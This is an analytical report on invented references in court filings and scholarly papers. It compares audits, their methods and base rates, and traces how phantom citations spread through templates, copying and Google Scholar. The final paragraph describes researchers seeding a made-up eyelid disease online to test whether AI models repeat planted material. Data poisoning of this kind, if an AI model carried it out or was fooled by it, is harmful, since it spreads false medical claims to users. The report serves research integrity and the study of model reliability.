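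The Nebraska Supreme Court had been cautious about attributing a brief to AI even when the evidence was stronger. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case from March 2026, a brief contained at least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations, and the opposing party asserted that AI had produced them. The court did not believe the lawyer's explanations, according to Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors ‘Lacks Credibility’* (2026). Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports that the court still described the brief only as "potentially AI-generated".

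People who compile lists of incidents are not always so careful. Axis Intelligence, which keeps a tracker of AI failures, listed *State v. Smith* among 48 documented incidents and gave generative AI as the system involved. Its entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately. But Newsroom America pointed out that Axis's own published rules exclude judgments that find false citations without establishing their origin. The entry itself misrepresents its source in a way, because the judgment doesn't support the category Axis put it in.

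Someone alleged that *The AI Paradox*, a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. This case is harder still, because Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case.

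Swedish law defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that a researcher commits intentionally or through gross negligence. An author can therefore publish a wrong reference, even one from a chatbot, without committing misconduct, so the dismissal clears Dignum of the charge but doesn't establish how the errors arose. Her explanation is reasonable. Someone who shortens a bibliography can easily merge two neighbouring entries and leave one paper's title under another paper's authors, which looks just like a chimeric reference from a model. Earlier drafts would often settle the question, but outsiders rarely see them. Without such evidence, neither her book nor *State v. Smith* belongs in a count of AI fabrications.

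Detection software can't yet reliably identify AI-written court filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study in which one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of California court complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. To calibrate such tools, the researchers built a set of test documents from Charlotin's database, reasoning that errors so bad must have involved AI. They are probably right about most entries, but *State v. Smith* shows why a few may be mislabeled.

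### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. The decision must discuss the use of AI, "whether established or merely alleged", in more than a passing reference. The court must also have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, which includes false quotations and misrepresented law as well as invented cases. An opponent's allegation isn't normally enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and calls this a judgment call. He doesn't try to track every fake citation. An entry may cover one bad reference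 or dozens, and the outcome may be only a warning.

The rule means that many entries rest on inference. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Of the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database listed the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the lawyers' entries, or 79%.

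Charlotin's count of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models, which would fit the controlled tests. But the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete, because he adds some decisions late. His database has 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the database held only 712 cases in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added well over a hundred older decisions since then. He will probably find more from the autumn of 2026 too. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

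Even a complete list of decisions would not show how often filings contain fabrications. A fabrication enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin can find the decision. Nobody knows what share of filings with fabrications meet all three conditions. If half do, the 2,334 decisions represent about 4,700 filings, and if one in fifty do, they represent nearly 117,000.

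Two people who regularly read court decisions about AI fabrications disagree about the scale of the problem. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Matthew Lee, a London barrister who keeps a separate British list, thinks the problem is still significant and has said the known cases may be the tip of the iceberg, because many lower courts don't publish their decisions. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that being listed does not prove that anyone used AI.

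The lists also don't show who is most to blame. People representing themselves account for 64% of Lee's first 100 entries, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them used AI. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that most came from solo practices or small firms. Small firms may make more of these errors, or they may have fewer colleagues to catch them before filing. Charlotin covers the United States especially well because American court records are easier to get, which partly explains the large American share.

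Stanford HAI found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. If AI drafting is that common elsewhere, the known cases of fabrication are a tiny fraction of AI-assisted filings. But a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, usually sets out facts and cites few precedents, so a model has less opportunity to invent precedents there than in an appeal brief.

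Outside the courts, selection bias is worse because journalists choose which incidents become known. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, describes five cases that embarrassed governments, but that number reflects the length of the article and doesn't measure how common such cases are. An invented source in a famous firm's report on AI is more newsworthy than one in a council's drainage plan, so the reported cases can't rule out that fabrications are more common in obscure documents.

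## Audits that count invented references in published work

Unlike case reports, audits cover whole collections of papers, so they can estimate how common invented references are. The two largest appeared in May 2026. Each covered about 2.5 million papers, but the rates they found for biomedical articles differ about twentyfold.

### Subtracting the errors that came before chatbots

Zhao and colleagues took papers from four open archives. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical articles already published in journals, and the team drew a random tenth of its papers from 2020 to 2025. Together the papers contain 111 million references.

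Software extracted the title from each reference and looked for it in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly works. It accepted inexact matches, so small misprints didn't prevent a match, and it found 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed unmatched items that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Some of the remaining titles had been badly extracted, and a second attempt reduced the share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself, or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

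Because the references left unmatched after these steps may still be real, Zhao and colleagues don't say which ones are invented, and compare the unmatched share over time instead. It was fairly steady in every archive until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They treat that level as the normal rate of misprints and gaps in the databases, and anything above it as invention:

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

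If the unmatched share of references was 1.00% up to 2022 and 1.27% in August 2025, the estimated share of invented references would be 0.27%, or 27 in every 10,000. Nobody could tell which 27 of the 127 unmatched references were invented. Zhao and colleagues used a regression to make this comparison for each month.

| Archive | References checked | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
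|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025, and the estimate of 146,932 invented references for the year assumes that the trends continued through December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers scaled up from a one-in-ten sample, so a small error in that archive's rate would change the total a lot.

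The method assumes that genuine references have not become harder to match, which may be wrong. Databases have had years to list works cited in 2020, but only months to list the newest works cited in 2025. In PubMed Central, a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point in the share of references that are genuine but unlisted would account for the whole estimate. But this lag should mostly affect the newest papers, and the unmatched share had already begun to climb in 2023. Zhao and colleagues also report that other versions of the calculation gave consistent results.

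Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. A title that several papers have cited also passes, even if the work doesn't exist, so the audit is less likely to count an invented reference the more often authors copy it. "Education governance and datafication", the paper that Williamson never wrote, could count as real under this rule.

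In the same Google Scholar searches, Zhao and colleagues found more and more citation-only entries that they could not link to any real publication. The rate has risen steeply since 2024, and they saw the pattern in all four archives.

### AI use, moderators and journals

To test whether AI was behind the rise, Zhao and colleagues used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much AI-assisted writing each arXiv subfield contained. Subfields with more of it tended to have more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Individual papers showed the same pattern. But this correlation leaves most of the variation between subfields unexplained, and the wording of an abstract shows how researchers polished their prose, which may have little to do with where they found their references.

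Authors who cited invented works tended to be newcomers. On arXiv, last authors on these papers had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central they had 27.4% fewer. Solo authors and small teams also cited invented works at higher rates than large teams. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist, and someone working alone has no co-author who might notice. Real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more than researchers named in real references from the same month and field. A model that predicts likely words would be expected to produce names that appear often in its training data.

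arXiv's moderators screen submissions, but they don't audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and estimated that by August 2025 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references that authors submitted were in manuscripts that got through.

To see whether journals removed unmatched references, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained them with the published versions in PubMed Central. They found that 85.3% of the references counted as invented were still there. Some of these may have cited genuine works missing from the databases, and journals would have had no reason to remove those.

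The figure also leaves out every preprint that no journal accepted. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published papers. Shockman's figure and the 85.3% can both be right if journals reject many manuscripts with invented references but rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

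### Identifying invented references one at a time

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues also audited PubMed Central, and published their results as a research letter in *The Lancet*. They tried to identify each invented reference. According to HealthDay (2026), they collected 2,471,758 open-access papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, containing 125.6 million references. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the PubMed database of biomedical literature, and excluded the other 23%.

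According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz's team used software to fetch the record behind each identifier and compare it with the reference. When the two disagreed, filters removed likely false alarms, and the software searched for the remaining cited works in PubMed, Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as real but with the wrong identifier if the work turned up in any of them, and as fabricated if it turned up in none.

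The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Review articles, which summarise the evidence for doctors and other researchers, had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. In a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

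The audit's precision, the share of flagged references that really are invented, was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be genuine. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all invented references that the method finds. The total is therefore a fairly solid minimum, but the number of missed references is unknown. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had tested its AI-assisted method on 500 records but had published too few details about how it worked.

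Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers when the team checked in February. Many of these papers were only months old, and their publishers may not have known about the fabricated references. The figure is better evidence of how rarely publishers correct papers without prompting than of how they respond to complaints.

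### A twentyfold gap in PubMed Central

Measured per reference, the two audits' rates differ by a factor of about twenty. CIDRAP gives Topaz's rate for the end of 2025 as 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. The team checked about 39 references per paper on average, so roughly 0.013% of the references it checked were invented. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for August 2025. Their figure for that month alone, 8,140 invented references, is twice the number Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers.

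Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which probably explains much of the gap. Unlike most real biomedical papers, an invented paper has no identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that authors seldom supply these numbers, and that software at the publisher or at PubMed Central adds most of them by matching each reference to the closest record. If so, the team could find an invented reference only when the software had wrongly matched it to a real paper, and most other invented references would be among the 23% that the team excluded.

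Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it implies a believable rate. If 0.27% of all references are invented and almost all of those lack an identifier, then about 1.2% of references without identifiers are invented.

The two audits also required different levels of proof. Topaz's filters reduced the risk of calling a genuine reference fabricated, but they may have discarded some invented ones. Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the old level, including any genuine references that had become harder to find.

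A third audit suggests that Topaz's team missed many cases. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to sample more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The company's software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand. Of those, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear.

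Those 65 are about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the share that Topaz's team found for 2025. The true share is probably higher, because the software flagged some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand. The sample covered all subjects, so it doesn't directly test the biomedical figure, and it doesn't confirm Zhao's rate either. Naddaf and Quill calculate that, if the sample is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 contain invalid references. That number counts publications, so it can't be compared directly with Zhao's 146,932, which counts references in only four archives.

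### Smaller audits with hand-checked results

Researchers can check suspicious references by hand when the collection is smaller. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three series of computational linguistics conferences. Their software searched references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences, and flagged at least one as suspicious in 2,950 papers. They then checked each paper's flagged references by hand until they found an invented one or ran out. They found invented references in 295 papers. The number rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%).

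Their results also show that a single flag is weak evidence of an invented reference. Only about 5% of papers with one suspect reference contained an invented one, compared with 61% of papers with four suspects. All ten papers with nine or more suspects contained at least one invented reference. Parsing errors and gaps in the databases often produce one false alarm in a paper but rarely produce nine.

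*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered 56,381 papers from eight conferences on machine learning and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that software had flagged. More than half were valid, and another fifth pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Of these, 603 were untraceable and the rest had serious errors, such as the wrong title for a real work.

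These invalid references appeared in 1.07% of the papers. The yearly share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Subtracting the earlier level, as Zhao and colleagues do, leaves an increase of 0.72 percentage points, so the earlier level accounts for more than half of the 2025 rate. One of the untraceable references is in a security paper from 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. It cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference. Xu and colleagues searched that conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper.

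In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues examined computing education research published since 2021. They selected 464 candidates from 113,588 references and confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. At the field's main American conference, invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Seventeen of the 30 combined a real title with false authors, so an audit that matched only titles would have passed them. Zhao and colleagues expected such cases to be relatively minor. Denny's ratio probably overstates how common they are, because the team looked for wholly invented works only among references that named a computing education venue. But it still suggests that title-only audits miss a sizeable group.

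Even audits of the same conference can produce different rates. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, or about 1%, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Russinovich and colleagues used a different automated checker on 2025 papers from NeurIPS and a much smaller security conference. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reports that roughly one paper in twenty had at least two references that were probably invented. The papers are largely the same, so most of this fivefold difference must come from the checkers and the rules for calling a reference invented.

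### From 17.0% to 0.14%

In January 2026 İlter, of Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. He called this stable level an "equilibrium of decay". A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures. İlter rechecked his software and data, and in November he published a correction that lowered the figure to 0.14%.

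The original software extracted the references from PDF files and often lost the spaces between words. When that happened, it read a DOI and the words after it as one long identifier, which did not resolve, and recorded the reference as a hallucination. It also treated fragments of tables and captions as references. It extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, though those 16 contained a third of the references.

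İlter traced all 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms and found that none was an invented reference. The new audit automatically verified 652 of them as references to real works, and another 208 matched nothing in the authors' reference lists. İlter also found that his collection covered about four and a half months of papers, not the 16 months the first version had described.

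For the new audit he read the reference lists from the authors' typesetting files, which avoided the problem of lost spaces. This produced 9,281 references from all 50 papers. He set aside 269 that were web pages, software and the like, or that he could not check. Software verified 8,645 of the remaining 9,012 and found another 41 that were real but had a faulty identifier. That left 326 to review by hand.

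Most of the 326 were real too, including 19 works that the databases didn't list. He judged that 13 were invented, nine of them chimeric. One cites "ContrastiveMix" as a paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about searching for documents across languages. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first version had extracted no references.

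İlter prepared the verdicts behind the new figure with help from Claude and reviewed them himself, but no one else checked them. His 95% confidence interval, 0.08% to 0.25%, assumes that each reference is independent, but the invented ones came in clusters. Without the paper that contained seven of them, the rate would be about 0.07%. The result is lower than Zhao's 0.39% for arXiv, where all 50 surveys were posted, but three more papers like the worst one would close most of the gap.

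### Why most flags can be wrong

Before the review by hand, İlter's new software flagged 49 references as possible fabrications. For 37 of them, it found no similar work. For the other 12, the identifier belonged to a different work and the software could not find the cited title. The following table compares these flags with the final verdicts.

| | Invented | Not shown to be invented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
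| Flagged | 5 | 44 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,955 | 8,963 |
| Total | 13 | 8,999 | 9,012 |

Five of the 49 flagged references were invented, a precision of 10%. The software missed eight other invented references, so its recall was 38%. Reporting all 49 flags as invented references would have overstated the true count of 13 almost fourfold.

Yet the software wrongly flagged only 44 of 8,999 references, or 0.5%. Precision was low because there were so few invented references to find. Their share of the whole collection is called the base rate, and precision depends on it:

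precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With İlter's base rate of 0.14%, this gives a precision of 10%. If 2% of the references had been invented, close to Zhao's estimate for SSRN, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 62%. So even when a checker does well on a test set full of fakes, most of the references it flags in ordinary lists can be real.

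The software classed the eight invented references it missed as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Comparing authors' names did not help much. İlter's second pass flagged 67 references whose titles matched a real work but whose authors did not, and only four were invented.

The other audits deal with false positives in different ways. Sakai's, Xu's and Denny's teams checked the flagged references by hand, which removes false positives but can't find invented references that the software missed. Zhao and colleagues subtract the expected number of false positives from the total, which works as long as the false positive rate stays the same. The first version of İlter's audit neither checked flagged references by hand nor subtracted false positives.

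### Thinly spread or concentrated

Zhao and colleagues conclude that many papers each contain a little contamination. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. İlter concludes that problems with references cluster in a few papers, because two papers contained 11 of the 13 invented references he found and 46 papers had none.

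Much of the disagreement between İlter and Zhao and colleagues comes from how they measured concentration. The worst paper in İlter's audit had seven invented references out of 336, or about 2%, so Zhao and colleagues would have put it in their lightly affected group. They reject the idea that a few largely fake papers cause most of the problem, and İlter's data don't support it either.

Topaz counted 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Most of these papers (2,564) had only one or two, while 246 had three or more. Those 246 papers (9%) must therefore contain between 738 and 1,482 of the invented references (18% to 37%), so checking the worst papers first would find a disproportionate share.

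### AI, paper mills or indexing

None of the large audits can show that a model wrote a particular reference. Topaz's team lists paper mills and intentional misconduct as other possible causes, along with changes in which journals PubMed Central includes. If the archive had added many careless journals in 2024, its rate of invented references would have risen even if no author had behaved differently.

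That can't be the main cause everywhere, because Zhao and colleagues found the same rise in three preprint archives that don't depend on journals. Gaps in the search databases can't explain all of it either, because Sakai's and Denny's teams checked suspect references by hand and still found sharp increases, although they covered only computing-related fields.

Paper mills clearly account for some of the invented references. Topaz's team found 11 papers from 2025 in a single surgical journal with the same two core authors. Together they had 15 invented references, on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. But mills sell places on author lists, so their papers should tend to have several authors, and Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of invented references among solo authors and small teams. Mills also have less reason to post preprints, since their customers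 usually want journal publications. Mills can use chatbots too, so AI and paper mills aren't always competing explanations.

AI use is the best explanation for most of the increase because it fits the correlation with AI-assisted writing, the rise across several fields, and the low, fairly steady rates before 2023. The timing is harder to explain, since both large audits put the steepest rise in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team points to the 100 to 200 days that a journal article takes from submission to publication, but preprints appear much faster and show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with newer AI tools that search for literature and compile references themselves. That would fit the preprints better, but the team has no direct data on which tools authors used.

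### What the audits don't count

All these audits cover scholarly papers, mostly ones that are free to read. The same reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article described a paywalled materials science paper from 2025 with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". PubMed doesn't index the journal, so Topaz's team could not have found the paper. Zhao and colleagues think invented sources are probably more common in government reports, legal filings and journalism, which have no comparable indexes. The lack of indexes is also why nobody has measured this.

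The totals also count every invented reference equally. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the *Lancet* audit for not separating references that support a paper's conclusions from those that merely fill out an introduction. An invented trial can change the result of a treatment review, whereas an invented paper in a list of background reading probably changes nothing.

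The audits' largest omission is misrepresented sources, which pass every test described here. Hosseini calls citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete the "bigger and more important problem". People misrepresented sources long before chatbots, so researchers would need a baseline here too. They could sample papers from before and after 2023, read the cited works and compare how often those works support the claims citing them. That would take far more work than looking up titles, and none of these audits attempted it.

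## What happens to a fabrication after publication

An audit counts an invented reference every time it appears. Fifty papers citing the same nonexistent work add fifty to the total, whether fifty authors each got the reference from a chatbot or one did and the others copied it. Anyone who wants to stop the spread needs to know which happened, because quickly correcting the first paper prevents later errors if authors copy from one another but changes little if chatbots keep inventing the same work.

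### One paper that nobody wrote

"Education governance and datafication" is the best-documented example. Williamson came across two versions, which share little but the title. One names him as sole author and gives volume 20, issue 3 of the *European Educational Research Journal*, pages 279–296. The other adds Nelli Piattoeva as co-author and gives *Education and Information Technologies*, volume 27, pages 3515–3531. Both draw on his real career. He has published in the first journal and written with Piattoeva, and he researches education, governance and datafication.

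When Tay looked into the case, a single Google Scholar entry for the paper had 43 citations. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes a later study of 137 papers that cite the same paper. The study's author found them through both Google Scholar and ordinary Google searches, so the higher count is partly due to a wider search, and citations did not necessarily triple.

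The references in those papers recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and nearly 30% were duplicates. An author who pastes a reference from another paper reproduces it exactly. If the study counted every exact repeat as a duplicate, pasting can account for at most about 40 of the 137 papers. The other authors either got separately invented references or changed the one they copied. An author may change a reference by retyping it badly or by asking a chatbot to tidy the list, which is how Claude introduced errors into citations for Anthropic's lawyers.

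The study's author also asked ChatGPT how it produces citations, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence of how it works.

A more useful test involved ten AI-written essays on datafication and school governance. Most of their references were genuine or partly accurate, but 9.2% were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson reference. An author can therefore get this reference from a chatbot without seeing a paper that cites it. However, the match doesn't show whether the chatbot composed the reference or, if it had web search, found it on a page.

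### Copied or invented again

Before language models, an identical mistake in two papers was good evidence of copying. In a 2003 study that Tay cites, Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints in reference lists to estimate that about 20% of authors read what they cite.

Chatbots make a shared wrong reference weaker evidence of copying, because two people who have never read each other's work can ask similar questions and get the same wrong reference. The more predictable the reference, the weaker the evidence. Suppose that copying always reproduces a reference exactly, and that a model asked independently gives the same version with probability *q*. An exact match then favours copying over reinvention by a factor of 1/*q*. The match is strong evidence of copying if the model gives that version once in 1,000 attempts, but if it does so one time in three, the factor is only three and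 other evidence could easily outweigh it.

Nobody seems to have measured *q* for Williamson's paper. Researchers could do it by asking several models thousands of times for sources on the topic, with web search switched off. Models trained on text collected before the reference first appeared would be the most informative, since they can't have memorised it. Page numbers would be better evidence than the title, because it is easy to see why a model would combine "education", "governance" and "datafication" with Williamson's name, but there is no obvious reason why it would produce pages 279–296.

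Tests of how often different models invent the same thing have had mixed results. In Naser's data, the scholarly databases contained 95.6% of the works that more than three of the ten models cited. At most 4.4% of these references were therefore false, so different models seldom cited the same nonexistent work.

AI models repeat an invented name much more readily than a whole invented reference. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Pacifici, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report on a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw, which found two invented people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, in hundreds of AI-generated documents that different people had produced independently. The pair appear as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors. Copying is a poor explanation for that range, because someone writing a thriller has no reason to take characters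 from a paper about volcanoes. A name is only two words long, whereas to repeat a whole reference, a model also has to produce the same title, journal, year, volume and pages.

Other clues can point to copying. Two papers may share a run of references in the same order, with the same misspellings, or the later paper may cite the earlier one. An author may still have the chatbot conversation or, as apparently happened with the dental article, have a good idea of where a corrupted citation came from. Checking these clues requires comparing papers in pairs, which few people have done.

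Xu and colleagues traced one clear path, in which a paper at a leading conference gave the wrong details for a real work and later papers copied the mistake. They also found one faulty reference in 16 papers at three AI conferences, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations to it. They suspect this error came from a button that gives users a ready-made reference, because the button supplies the same wrong title. If they are right, the error could have reached all 16 papers without being copied from one to another.

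We can't tell as confidently which routes produced the 137 citations of Williamson's paper. *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (University of Edinburgh, 2026) reports that he has described the article as having a "life of its own", which suggests that authors pass it on, and some probably do. Tay thinks that people cited the Google Scholar entry and copied reference lists, while chatbots found the reference on web pages and invented variants that Google Scholar then merged into the same entry. All four would produce a growing citation count with many inconsistent versions.

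Çıtak (2025) reports that Andrew Heiss of Georgia State University traced invented sources through Google Scholar and found dozens of published articles citing variations of them.

### A phantom that came from a template

Authors can also repeat a fabrication because they all started from the same document. Elsevier's formatting example, "The art of writing a scientific article", spread this way. Of the 398 citing papers that Harzing and Kroonenberg counted, nearly 90% were in conference proceedings, and nearly two thirds of those were in Procedia, an Elsevier proceedings series.

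To trace how the phantom reference spread, Harzing looked at the 20 most-cited papers that cited it and could open 12. The reference came first in the list in six and last in three, which suggested that authors had left it there by accident. She then found a conference template that still contained it. Elsevier later changed the year in its example from 2000 to 2010, and some citations to the 2010 version followed, almost certainly copied from the new example and not from an older paper.

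Very few people had to be careless for this to happen. Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 papers Procedia had published contained the phantom.

In eight of the 12 papers, the text cited the phantom reference in support of an unrelated statement, which is more serious than leaving a harmless, unused example in the reference list. Harzing suspects that numbered references hid the mismatch from authors and editors, and that faulty typesetting software may have made it worse.

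The story received wide press coverage in 2017, including in *The Times* of London. *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) reported that citations of the phantom reference had nevertheless passed 500. Another 19 journal articles had cited it in 2018 and 2019, and eight of the 11 that Harzing could open used it to support a claim. Citations per year fell, but Harzing attributes that largely to Elsevier closing the two Procedia series that had supplied most of them. Publicity seems to have reduced citations less than closing the series did, although some of the later articles may have been in preparation before the story broke.

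Like the template, a chatbot can give the same false reference to many authors who don't know of each other. Its inventions are harder to trace because it varies its wording, while the template gave everyone the same text. They are also harder to stop, because nobody can simply delete a reference from a model as an organiser can delete a line from a template. The chatbot's inventions also fit the topic. A reader of a paper on semiconductors might wonder why it cites an article about writing, but "Education governance and datafication" seems to belong in a paper about school data.

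### How an index seems to confirm a paper

A careful author who doubts a reference will probably paste its title into Google Scholar. For Williamson's paper, the search brings up an entry with authors, a year and a citation count. The label "[CITATION]" precedes the title, and the entry usually has no abstract or link to the text. Someone who knows what the label means will be suspicious, but others may assume that the article is behind a paywall.

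That assumption is often reasonable. Tay's own blog posts have such entries, because scholarly papers cite them and Google Scholar doesn't index the posts themselves. Xu and colleagues describe a harder case, a paper on detecting malicious hardware that appears only in Google Scholar's citation records. They suspect that it is an internal or restricted document, because the same group of researchers keeps citing it, but they still classed it as untraceable. An outsider can't tell from the entry alone whether a paper is real but inaccessible or was never written.

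The citation count can also mislead readers, because citations that look independent may have been copied by authors who never saw the document. If 42 of 43 citations were copied from the first, all 43 together provide no more evidence that the document exists than a single citation would. People have deliberately exploited citation counts. Richardson (2025), writing about a scheme that sells citations, recalls Ike Antkare, a fictitious researcher who became one of the most highly cited scientists in Google Scholar around 2010. Richardson argues that Google has done nothing about such manipulation since.

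In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues distinguish between whether a cited work can be found and whether it is authentic. They checked more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers, mostly on AI in education, and found that 69 contained at least one reference they couldn't verify. They were most surprised that a search could seem to confirm that such works existed.

A newly invented reference has no other sources to support it, so checking its link can expose it. In May 2026 the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom with 31 references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that at least nine of them either did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. One was an article attributed to Brendan Cantwell of Michigan State University, who said he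 hadn't written it. The editorial's Google Scholar links for that article and another invented paper both led to a message that the service couldn't find them.

So a quick search is good at catching an invention that has appeared once but bad at catching one that many papers have repeated. An editor who relies on it will let through the fabrications that are already spreading. This matters in practice because Zhao and colleagues found that citation-only entries are multiplying.

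The entries can also reach people who never use Google Scholar. Tay notes that library catalogues, reference managers and academic social networks reuse its data. Some publishing platforms offer a library link beside each reference. If the paper doesn't exist, the link can still open what looks like a normal catalogue record, with an option to request a copy from another library.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to avoid the problem by showing only references they can match to a work in their own index. A smaller risk is that, if the matching is too loose, the software may match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and add a false citation to that paper's count. But search tools built on these indexes are much less likely to show users a paper that doesn't exist. Tay checked 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and concluded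 that they almost never invent references. The remaining errors were mostly small mistakes in details copied from the index, and real papers that didn't support the claim.

### A disease made up to see who would repeat it

Early in 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began a test by publishing material about "bixonimania", an eyelid skin condition they had made up. The word is odd enough that nobody else would plausibly come up with it independently for the same condition. If it turned up in an AI's answer to someone who hadn't typed it, it must have come from the planted material or from something that repeated it.

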